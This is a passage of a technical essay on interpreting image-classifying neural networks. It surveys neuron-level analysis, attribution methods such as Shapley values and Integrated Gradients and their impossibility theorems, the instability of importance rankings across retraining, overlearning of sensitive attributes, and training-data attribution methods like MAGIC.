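Cammarata argues mainly against superposition. Even if that argument succeeds, single neurons may not be the right variables. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways in which a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. In the simplest, there are no more concepts than neurons, but each concept doesn't correspond to a single neuron. Suppose one neuron outputs the amount of fur plus the amount of metal in a picture, and another outputs fur minus metal. Both neurons respond to both properties, but adding their outputs and halving the result gives the exact amount of fur. The loan formula with its sum and difference had the same structure.

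Some evidence of such combinations comes from InceptionV1 itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers, which researchers had considered readable. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. They also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

According to 高, Cammarata replies that the patterns from autoencoders respond several times more broadly than the original neurons and may be products of the tool. That could be true of many patterns, but a detector that fits into a gap between known curve detectors is harder to dismiss that way. A curve at an intermediate angle probably activates the neurons on either side of the gap, and their joint activity identifies it. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) compromise by starting from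 the neuron but splitting a polysemantic one into several features, according to which circuit activates it.

The answer may also differ between parts of a network. Many modern networks have a shared channel, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to have something like superposition in that channel but not in their neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. If image networks with such a channel are similar, an investigator could read the neurons but still struggle to untangle the signals between layers.

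Combinations also tend to work better in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In the face experiments, readouts that drew on thousands of neurons found faces in networks whose best single channels were only slightly selective. Newsroom America reports that Cammarata considers the importance of combinations an open question.

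### From names to proportions

A complete list of named neurons would show which variables a network uses, but not how much each one counts. A neuron can have a clear name and no effect on the answer, like the final-layer outputs in the network that counted squares.

For the last layer, the calculation is simple, because each category score is a sum:

score = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the outputs of the last layer of neurons and the p's are the parameters for that category. If a neuron for patterned cloth has an output of 4 for one photograph and a parameter of 0.5 for "bow tie", it adds 2 points to the "bow tie" score. A face neuron with an output of 3 and a parameter of 0.2 adds 0.6 points. Anyone with the parameters can calculate these contributions for every last-layer neuron and every category.

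Neurons in earlier layers affect the score through many later ones, so their contributions can't be read off in this way. A researcher can instead switch a neuron off and run the picture again:

effect of a neuron = score with the neuron on − score with the neuron off

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, used this approach to study the role of neurons, and David Bau's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied it to a network that recognises scenes. *What One Neuron Knows* reports that the network used neurons for snow, mountains, trees and houses to identify ski resorts. When the researchers set those neurons to zero, the network could no longer recognise ski resorts. By changing the neurons' values in other ways, they could make it classify the scene as a bedroom. This is about as close as anyone has come to the ideal answer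 for an image classifier, which is a short list of named variables with evidence that the network uses them. However, it covers only one category, and switching off all four variables together doesn't show how much each contributed.

Circuit tracing gives more detail. It follows the effect of each neuron on later neurons and finally on the score. Running the picture again for every neuron would be slow, so researchers often use an estimate:

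estimated effect = output of the neuron × change in the score per unit of output

The backward calculation used in training gives the second factor for all neurons at once. The estimate is less accurate when changing a neuron slightly and switching it off completely have different effects, as they can in a nonlinear network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built a tracing method of this kind for language models. They found that a model's computations can be described with as few active units using neurons as using sparse autoencoders, which removes one reason for preferring the autoencoders.

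Both methods can mislead when a neuron's weaker outputs matter. People usually name a neuron after the pictures or texts that activate it most. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, reports that the highest outputs account for only a tiny part of a neuron's effect, and that weaker outputs often come from quite different inputs. A researcher might then correctly measure the effect of a "snow" neuron but wrongly credit all of it to snow. The paper proposes describing each neuron as a weighted mixture of concepts, which would divide its effect among them. Tigges and colleagues found that strong outputs had most of the influence in their language model, but they counted roughly the top and bottom 3% of outputs as strong. The two results may be compatible if Oikarinen and Weng's "highest" range is much narrower.

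For image classifiers, this work has produced part of an answer: the curve detectors, the circuit for cars and dogs, and the ski resorts. A full account would include a tested description of every neuron and its average effect on each category. Switching off 10,000 neurons one at a time for 50,000 pictures takes 500 million runs, which is feasible on current hardware. The harder problem is that neurons, like the cues to race in X-rays, may substitute for one another, so they would also need to be tested in groups. Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million pairs, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

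Testing only a few channels takes far fewer runs. The normal AlexNet in Xu and colleagues' experiment had four face-selective channels, which can be switched off in only 15 combinations. Researchers could switch off each combination while the network classifies photographs of people wearing bow ties, then compare the drop in the "bow tie" score with the drop from switching off other channels. This would show how much the network relies on those four. Other channels also carry information about faces, so even a drop of zero wouldn't prove that the network ignores faces.

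## The view that no single set of importances exists

On this view, the question of how much each variable counts has no answer until someone defines "importance", which can mean several things that agree only in simple cases. Even a full set of measurements on a network may not give each variable a fixed share, because neurons and cues can substitute for one another.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

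People who want to know what share each variable contributes usually use attribution methods. Many of these methods compare the picture with a baseline, such as an all-black image or a collection of training pictures, and divide the difference in the network's score among the variables.

The best-known attributions are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings among the players in a cooperative game. Start from the baseline and switch the variables to their values in the picture, one at a time and in random order. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in the score at its turn, over all possible orders:

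Aⱼ = sum over all groups S of [s! (p − s − 1)! / p!] × [f(S and j) − f(S)]

Here p is the number of variables, S is each group of variables that leaves out variable j, and s is the number of variables in S. f(S) is the score when the variables in S have their values from the picture and the rest keep their baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before j. If the baseline is a collection of pictures, the method averages the result over them. SHAP is a popular program that approximates these values.

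Integrated Gradients, another common method, gradually fades the baseline b into the picture x:

Aⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ (slope of f for variable j at the point b + t(x − b)) dt

The method measures how fast the score changes with variable j at each value of t from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the average rate by the total change in the variable.

Shapley values have two properties that people find attractive, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. The first is completeness, which means that the contributions add up to the whole difference in score:

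A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₚ = f(x) − f(b)

The second is linearity. If the score is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then Aⱼ is the number the method would give for fⱼ alone.

The methods work very well for such sums. For example, the horsepower formula can be used to compare a car that has a top speed of 130 miles per hour and a two-litre engine with a baseline car of the same length that has a top speed of 110 and a 1.6-litre engine. Top speed contributes 2.466 × 20 = 49.3 horsepower, displacement contributes 0.063 × 400 = 25.2, and length contributes nothing. Switching from metres to centimetres changes none of these numbers, so the problem with units disappears. The methods run into difficulty when the effect of one variable depends on another.

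### Eyes and mouth

A hypothetical face detector has only two variables, whether the eyes are visible and whether the mouth is. It outputs 1 for a face and 0 otherwise. Neither feature is visible in the baseline picture.

Suppose the detector needs both the eyes and the mouth. If the eyes are added first, the score stays at 0 until the mouth raises it to 1, so the mouth gets all the credit. In the other order, the eyes get it. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2. Now suppose either feature is enough. Whichever is added first raises the score to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/2.

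The two detectors have the same Shapley values but behave differently. In a picture that shows both features, covering the mouth makes the first detector fail and has no effect on the second. A third detector adds half a point for each feature. Its Shapley values are also 1/2 for each feature, but covering the mouth halves its score.

| Measure, for the eyes | Needs both | Either is enough | Half a point each |
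|---|---|---|---|
| Score lost by covering the eyes when the mouth is visible | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Score gained by adding the eyes when the mouth is hidden | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With two variables, the Shapley value is the average of the two numbers above it. Integrated Gradients also gives the eyes the same importance in the first two detectors. If e and m stand for eyes and mouth, smooth versions of these detectors are e × m and e + m − e × m. During the fade, e and m both equal t, so the slope for the eyes is t in the first and 1 − t in the second, and both slopes average 1/2.

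A third number would tell the detectors apart. Each one has the form

score = (c₁ × eyes) + (c₂ × mouth) + (c₃ × eyes × mouth)

where the c's are 0, 0 and 1 for the detector that needs both, 1, 1 and −1 for the one that needs either, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the last. The third coefficient measures the interaction. An attribution method has to hand it out to the two features, and the information about how they work together is lost.

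Defenders of Shapley values can fairly reply that Shapley proved that only his way of dividing the total meets a short list of fairness conditions, so anyone who accepts the conditions gets a single set of numbers. But that set is unique only for a fixed list of variables. Suppose somebody divides the mouth into an upper and a lower lip, and the first detector needs to find the eyes and both lips. Each of the three now has a value of 1/3, so the eyes' share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3 although the detector works as before.

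### What the baseline changes

The Shapley values also depend on the baseline. The table gives the values for the eyes and then the mouth, for a picture that shows both.

| Baseline | Needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither visible | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Only the eyes visible | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Only the mouth visible | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| An equal mix of all four combinations | 3/8 and 3/8 | 1/8 and 1/8 |

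In the second row, the eyes have a value of 0, even though the detector can't work without them. The calculation is correct, because the eyes are visible in both the picture and the baseline and so explain none of the difference between the two scores. A value of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the detector ignores the eyes.

The same thing happens with real pictures. Integrated Gradients often uses an all-black image as its baseline, and the first factor in the formula is the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. A black pixel in the pupil of an eye therefore gets an importance of 0, however strongly the network responds to it. With a white baseline, the same pixel could get a large one, and white pixels would get 0.

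In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list five choices that define such methods: how to score a partial set of variables, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and what the contributions must add up to. They conclude that attributions mean something only relative to these choices, and propose a checklist for reporting them.

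### What an attribution can't tell anyone

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (preprint 2022, journal publication 2024) that the problem in the eyes-and-mouth example is general.

They consider somebody who wants to know how the score responds when one variable moves a little from its present value. This person has two hypotheses, for example that the score rises or that it falls, and has to choose between them using only the attributions. Tossing a coin would be right half the time under either hypothesis. Always choosing "rises" would be right every time under one and never under the other. For anybody who ignores the evidence, the two chances of being right add up to 1. The theorem states that with any complete and linear method,

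(lowest chance of being right if the score rises) + (lowest chance of being right if it falls) ≤ 1

where "lowest" refers to the least favourable network of each kind. Attributions therefore come with no guarantee of doing better than a guess.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the variable can vary continuously around its present value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the small range in question. The set of possible networks must also include ones that behave in either way near the picture and follow straight lines further away. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

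A case with one variable shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the score depends on the brightness of a single pixel, currently 0.5, and the baseline is black, or 0. Completeness requires the pixel's attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0, so if the two scores are equal, the attribution is 0. But the score could still be rising, falling or flat at 0.5, because the attribution doesn't depend on the score at 0.6. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the picture, then adjust the function further away until the attribution equals any number they choose. Linearity lets them do this for one variable without affecting the others.

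One objection is that the theorem is about the worst case, and training doesn't produce arbitrary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues respond by calculating an average for a family of very simple formulas, axⁿ − x with a random a. For the baselines they consider, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of cases.

They also ran experiments on three collections of small pictures (handwritten digits, items of clothing, and the objects and animals of CIFAR-10). For each collection, they trained ten convolutional networks and took 20 test pictures and a sample of ten pixels. They changed each pixel by up to 10% of its range in both directions and recorded the scores. They then used attributions to predict whether brightening the pixel would raise the score more than darkening it, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to the pixel. On the pictures, SHAP and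 Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing.

These experiments are weaker support for the theorem than they seem. Simpler methods, such as using the slope of the score at the picture, also did about as well as guessing. The slope is not a complete method, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it works for small enough changes. Something other than completeness must therefore have made the task hard, perhaps the tiny, irregular effect of a single pixel. Few people want to know about single pixels, but grouping them into regions doesn't restore the guarantee, because the theorem also covers groups of variables.

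In practice, people may mistake one quantity for another. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. As the table of baselines shows, a value of zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

### Asking the network directly

The same paper contains a result that points the other way. A researcher who wants to know how the score responds to certain changes can make those changes and look at the scores.

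Suppose that a score can't change faster than L times the change in a variable, and the question is whether it moves by at least ε when the variable increases by up to δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs of the network at random points in this range are enough for a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the effect about 92% of the time. This is because a score that changes at a limited rate can't rise sharply and fall back between two nearby points, so an effect of a given size must span a minimum width.

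The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of variables that can change together. For ten pixels, under similar conditions, the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. A computer can do that easily, but testing every combination of values in a whole photograph this way would be infeasible. Many networks can also change their scores much faster than L = 1 allows, which further increases the number of runs needed.

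Answering a narrower question takes much less computation. A researcher can find out whether covering the face in a photograph lowers the score for "bow tie" by running the network just twice. The theorem is not an objection to this kind of experiment, because the researcher observes the relevant behaviour instead of inferring it from an attribution.

### When one variable corrects another

Correlated variables cause a different difficulty. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss a model with two inputs, where the first is the target minus the second:

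x₁ = y − x₂

The second input, x₂, is independent of y, so on its own it is useless for predicting y. But the best model adds the two inputs, which cancels x₂ and leaves exactly y. Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and several other popular methods all assign it some importance.

Haufe and colleagues mention lighting as a possible suppressor in photographs. Suppose a network identifies a material by its shade, and the material's brightness in a photograph equals its shade plus the strength of the light. The network can correct for the light by subtracting the brightness of a white wall behind the material. It would fail without the wall, even though the wall's brightness alone carries no information about the material.

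Whether this network uses "the lighting" depends on whether the phrase means the pixels of the wall or the lamp. If somebody edits the photograph to brighten only the wall, the score changes. If they turn up the lamp and take a new photograph, the wall and the material both get brighter by the same amount and the score stays the same. So the network depends on the wall's pixels but not on the lamp, and anyone can check both findings by experiment.

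Haufe and colleagues think such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. They want an important variable to have at least a statistical association with the target. That requirement is sensible for someone looking for the causes of a disease, but it concerns the data, and a network may ignore a variable that is strongly associated with its labels. If using a variable means that changing it alone changes the output, the network does use the wall. Their stronger argument is that the inventors of popular attribution methods seldom say what the numbers are meant to measure, so nobody can check whether they are right.

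### Rankings that reverse after retraining

Someone might give up on exact proportions and ask only for a ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that even this can be too much to ask when variables are correlated. They consider three requirements:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts the variables in the order of their importance in the model.
- It is stable if it stays the same when somebody retrains the model.
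- It is complete if it puts one variable above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with completeness as a property of Shapley values.)

To prove this, suppose that the eyes and the mouth are always visible together in the training pictures. One network may come to rely more on the eyes and another more on the mouth, with equal accuracy. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say the eyes. If the ranking is stable, the eyes also come first for the second network. But that network relies more on the mouth, so the ranking isn't faithful.

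The argument depends mostly on the premise that retraining can produce two such models. Caraker and colleagues argue that it will if the two variables are interchangeable in the data and the training method doesn't favour either, because every model then has an equally good counterpart with the roles swapped. Each retrained model is equally likely to rely more on either variable, so two models disagree half the time about which counts more.

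Their main evidence comes from tables of numbers and from models made of many small decision trees. In one example, they trained 50 such models on measurements of breast tumours. Two of the measurements, a perimeter and an area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed between two models 48% of the time. Part of the instability came from testing each model on different patients. With the same test patients for every model, the share of unstable pairs of measurements fell from 37% to 23%.

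They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at pairs of variables with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which variable ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with at least 20 variables. Since a single pair can make a dataset unstable, this doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable.

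Two correlated variables switch places in the ranking only if they are also similarly important. In a collection of 32,581 loans, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging the importances, so that interchangeable variables come out about equal and tie in the ranking. In one simulation, averaging 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. In another, they fell from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the perimeter and the area, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. Averages of 50 never did, but the team had only 50 models, so every average may have contained the same ones.

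An average over 25 models describes what the training method tends to produce, but a hospital that has installed one of those models may want to know what that particular model relies on. That model's ranking, once calculated, stays the same until somebody retrains it. Under the theorem, people can still learn that ranking, but they can't assume it also holds for the next model.

### From tables to pictures

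Neighbouring pixels usually meet both conditions for reversals: they are strongly correlated and have similar importance. Caraker and colleagues included one set of images in their detailed tests, handwritten zeros and ones with 8 × 8 pixels, and found that 572 of its 2,016 pairs of pixels were unstable. But they treated the pixels as columns in a table and again used decision trees.

They did test neural networks on the tumour measurements. Among 20 networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. To measure the effect of SHAP's approximation, they recalculated the values for a single network 20 times, and only 11% were unstable. Most of the disagreement therefore came from real differences between the networks.

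The argument that reversals are inevitable does not carry over directly to convolutional networks. It requires that swapping two inputs gives another model of the same kind. If every input has its own parameters, a researcher can swap the parameters too. A convolutional network shares its parameters between patches, so it generally has no counterpart with two neighbouring pixels swapped. The short proof still holds, but somebody has to show that retrained image networks disagree.

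Equally accurate networks can differ in which inputs count most, at least when importance is measured pixel by pixel. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing. The networks in each group differed only in random details of training and had very similar accuracies. The team took pairs that gave the same answer for the same picture and checked how many of the highest-scoring inputs they shared. With four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, the networks' importance maps differed noticeably. On tabular data, different random starting parameters reduced the overlap more than other sources of randomness. This difference was weaker on pictures, but the team used another type of network for the tabular data, so they can't say whether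 the data or the network design was responsible.

Importances can still vary between training runs when they are assigned to units larger than pixels. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes 50 training runs of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, each with a resampled training set. The patches with the largest Shapley values varied noticeably from run to run, even for a picture that the model classified correctly. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, importance maps from networks with different random starts had an average correlation of only 0.52. Electrocardiograms differ from photographs, but neighbouring values are strongly correlated in both.

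Some summaries of attributions are more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) compares models by how strongly their attributions correlate across regions of the image. These correlations hardly changed when the researchers retrained ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 from other random starts. Because the method compares models, this result doesn't show that the attribution map for an individual picture is stable.

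Part of the disagreement between pixel maps may be harmless. Two networks may both respond to the eye, but if their highest scores fall on neighboring pixels, a test of overlap counts that as a difference. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a total for each group of correlated variables, and a region of a picture is a natural group. But the parts of a face usually appear together, so regions can be correlated too. If the eyes and the mouth are about equally useful, their order could reverse from one network to the next, as it does for perimeter and area, though none of these studies tested that.

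Even a perfectly stable map would show only which part of an image matters, not which property of that part. Tests in which researchers cover part of a face have the same limit.

### Several quantities with one name

None of these results shows that a fact about a given network cannot be known. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that certain summaries leave out what people want to know, and then show how to find it by running the network. Caraker and colleagues' theorem rules out a single ranking for many models, but each model still has its own ranking. In the eyes-and-mouth example, the numbers in the tables are all exact, and they differ because they were computed to answer different questions, as in the dispute over shape and texture.

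At least six quantities are called importance, and nothing inside the network determines which of them is the real one. They are the score lost by removing a variable, the score gained by adding it to a baseline, its share under Shapley's rule, the response to a small change in it, its association with the label in the data, and its average effect over many retrained networks. Someone who wants to know whether a hospital's network would fail without a certain cue needs the first, while someone choosing a training method needs the last.

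The view is therefore right to object to the phrase "in what proportion", which assumes that each variable contributes separately. When variables interact, the question is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. It may still be possible to know how the network depends on its variables. For the three detectors, a list of the scores for all four combinations of eyes and mouth describes that dependence completely.

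Such a list quickly becomes too long. A computer can run every combination of twenty regions, but an ordinary input picture contains 150,528 numbers, and the count of their combinations has more than 45,000 digits. Exact Shapley values for single pixels require all of these combinations, so programs have to approximate by sampling or by grouping pixels. This limit is practical, and it depends on how finely one divides the picture.

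## How much complete documentation of the training data reveals

Testing a finished network can take a very large number of runs, so it would be quicker to identify its variables from the training data. Suppose a developer has recorded every training image and its label, where the images came from, and who labelled them. Developers already write datasheets, which are shorter records without the images themselves. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) explains that datasheets describe how a dataset came about and what it is suitable for.

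An investigator who has the training pictures can count anything they can name, such as how many photographs labelled "bow tie" contain a face. These counts show which clues could have helped the network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they judged cancerous. Anyone who had counted the ink marks in the training photographs would probably have suspected this before the network was in use.

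A complete record can also rule out some variables. If all the training pictures are grey, the network can't have learned to connect a colour with a label. But the record doesn't show which of the available clues the network learned to use. Ink, dark patches and ragged outlines may all predict cancer in the same photographs, and a network could achieve a low loss with only some of them.

### Race in a network trained on gender

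The network may also pick up information unrelated to its labels, which Song and Shmatikov (2019) call overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained a small convolutional network to classify about 23,000 photographs of faces as male or female. Gender and race were almost unrelated in these photographs, with a correlation of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, so race was little help in predicting gender. They then trained a readout on the network's last layer before the output, using photographs labelled by race.

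They also tried to remove the information about race, which they call censoring. In one version, a second network predicts race from the representation during training, and the first network gets a penalty whenever the prediction is correct. The other version penalizes the estimated amount of information the representation contains about race and about the picture in general.

| | Gender correct | Race correct |
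|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary network | 90.4% | 62.2% |
| Censored with a second network | 90.2% | 53.3% |
| Censored with an information penalty | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Censoring removed about half of the readout's advantage over guessing. Song and Shmatikov then partly reversed the censoring by training another network to convert the censored representation into one from an uncensored network. This raised the readout's accuracy for race to 59.4% in the first version, but only to 54.3% in the second.

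Even when gender networks were trained on faces of a single race, readouts on them identified race in pictures of White, Black, Asian and Indian people with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as before. The networks' representations distinguished several races, although a record of the training data would have listed only one.

It is less clear that the networks learned this from their training. The readout had its own labelled examples of every race, and Song and Shmatikov didn't try it on an untrained network. Skin colour is visible in the pixels, and a network with random parameters would probably preserve some of that information too. There is some evidence that the gender training helped. With 2% as many pictures as in the original training data, a race classifier that started from the network's early layers was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch.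 With 4% to 10% as many, the advantage was between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

The experiment also doesn't show that the networks used race to classify gender, because the researchers didn't vary the apparent race of a face to see whether the gender score changed.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that it may be technically impossible to list everything a model learns, let alone control it, though their own results are a little more encouraging. A network that sorted scenes into indoor and outdoor also contained information about 365 specific types of scene, and a readout identified the correct type 31.0% of the time. The information penalty reduced this to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% for guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task by only 1.6 points. Censoring can therefore work, but somebody has to name the unwanted variable and supply training pictures that differ in it, and a training set with people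 of only one race has no pictures that differ in race.

### The same images, different networks

Even a perfect record of the images doesn't determine which network training produces. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new pictures of the same kind. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with identical settings except for the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. All 50 were about 75.9% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. Yet on average, a pair of these networks disagreed on 16% of the test pictures, and on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in more varied settings.

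Two networks can disagree even if they use the same variables, because a slight difference in how they weigh them can change the answer in a close case. The results on altered pictures are more informative. On heavily pixelated versions of the ImageNet pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times the standard deviation on normal pictures. Pixelation destroys fine detail, so the networks that lost the most accuracy probably relied on that detail more than the others did.

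Apicella and colleagues separated the sources of randomness. In some groups, the networks differed only in their starting parameters, in others only in the order of the images, and in others only in which neurons the program randomly switched off during training. On CIFAR-10, networks with nearly equal accuracy disagreed on up to about half of the test images, and none of the three sources was clearly the most important. This figure isn't comparable with the 16% above, because an image counts here even if only one network disagrees with the rest.

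The disagreement is much smaller for some tasks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50. The networks in each group differed only in the random initial weights of their last layer. Equally good networks disagreed on 1.2% of images in one group trained on blood cells and on 50% in one trained on breast ultrasounds. Larger networks that were more accurate were also more consistent. On one set of eye scans, for example, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1% with a larger network, and the share of images on which all the networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points.

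Changing a single starting parameter can be enough to produce a very different network. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made such a change to a ResNet-20 and repeated the rest of the training exactly. Mixing the parameters of the two resulting networks gave a clearly worse network than either, and reordering the neurons to match didn't help. Similarly small changes had much less effect when made as early as 0.5% of the way through training. Networks that had already trained on other pictures were also far more stable.

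A complete record would have to include the starting parameters, the order of the images and every other random choice. Apicella and colleagues recommend recording these separately, along with the software and hardware. With all of this, someone could repeat the training and get the same network, with the same parameters. The training-opacity that Søgaard describes would remain, because someone can repeat a calculation without being able to say why it came out as it did.

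### Removing images and retraining

The record is more useful for designing experiments. A researcher can remove every image of one kind, retrain the network, and compare the results, as Xu and colleagues did with faces. As with the blurred faces, this shows whether the network needed those images to acquire an ability, but not whether the original network uses the variable.

Randomness in training also makes such comparisons noisy. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained 40 ResNet-9 networks on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly each network favoured the correct category for a test picture. For a typical picture, randomness in training caused 3.43 times as much variance in this measure as the choice of half did. A difference between one network trained with a kind of image and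 one trained without it may therefore be mostly due to chance.

Averaging over several networks reduces the noise. With R networks for each version of the data,

variance from the seed / variance from the data = 3.43 / R

so about 35 networks per version would bring the noise down to a tenth of the signal. Removing a whole kind of image may change the network more than switching between random halves does, in which case fewer would be enough. The ratio was only 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models, probably because each run started from the same pretrained model.

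### Tracing an output to its training images

Data attribution estimates how much each training image influenced a particular output. The simplest method is to leave out one image at a time and retrain. A more efficient method, called datamodels, trains many networks on random subsets of the images. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which images were in the subset, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Each image's coefficient is its estimated influence. According to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), methods based on retraining typically need tens of thousands of training runs.

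Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the influence from a single training run. They give each training image a multiplier w, which is normally 1 and scales the image's effect on training. Setting it to 0 leaves the image out. The method then predicts the loss on one test picture:

predicted loss = actual loss + sum over images of Iᵢ × (wᵢ − 1)

Here Iᵢ is the rate at which the test picture's loss would change if the multiplier of image i increased slightly. Suppose the actual loss is 0.80, and I is −0.02 for one image and 0.01 for another. The predicted loss after removing both images is 0.80 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.81.

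The program finds the values of I by working backwards through the training:

1. It trains the network once, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of images, and saves enough information to reconstruct the parameters at every step.
2. It calculates how a small change in each final parameter would alter the loss on the test picture. The results form a list, d.
3. It goes back to the last training step and calculates how a larger multiplier for each image in that batch would have changed the parameters, and through them the loss on the test picture.
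4. It updates d so that it describes the effect of the parameters as they were before that step, then repeats the calculation for the step before, and so on back to the start.
5. It adds up each image's contributions from all the steps.

With the simplest training rule, the contribution of image i at one step is

−η × (gᵢ · d)

where η is the size of the training step and gᵢ lists how the loss on image i itself changes with each parameter. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. An image that pulls the parameters in a direction that also suits the test picture therefore gets a negative value, because it lowers the test picture's loss.

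To check MAGIC's predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and retrained a ResNet-9 from the same start each time. The predicted and actual losses had an average rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the earlier methods estimate the average effect of retraining over many seeds and so can't predict the peculiarities of a single run. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source library for data attribution, reports scores for MAGIC on a language model that are comparable to those originally reported.

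Earlier methods can still be useful. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK, a popular one, makes large errors but can distinguish the most influential training examples from those with little influence.

MAGIC's predictions get worse as more images are removed, because its formula assumes that the images' effects simply add up. Analyzing each test picture takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, which takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10. Covering all 10,000 test pictures would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, so MAGIC would lose most of its advantage over datamodels.

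The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the multipliers, and many standard training procedures don't respond that way. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point often solves this. That fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training is extremely sensitive only at the beginning. But the calculation then leaves out whatever the images contributed in those first steps.

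Data attribution identifies influential training images, but people still have to work out which variable in them matters. If the most influential images for a photograph of a bow tie all show a man's face above a white collar, the network may have learned from the face, the collar or the tie itself. An investigator would need to cover each one in turn to find out which.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method may offer a more direct route, since it is defined for any single number calculated from the finished network that varies smoothly with the parameters. A researcher could replace the loss with the drop in the "bow tie" score when the face is covered. The method would then estimate which training images made the network more or less reliant on faces. Ilyas and Engstrom didn't try this. Using the estimates to predict the effect of removing every image with a face would also be risky, because those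 images make up 17% of ImageNet and aren't a random selection.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to keep technical documentation for regulators. Under Annex IV, this must include, where relevant, datasheets that describe the training data, including its origin and main characteristics and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it. The developer of an image network can provide all of this by keeping good records.

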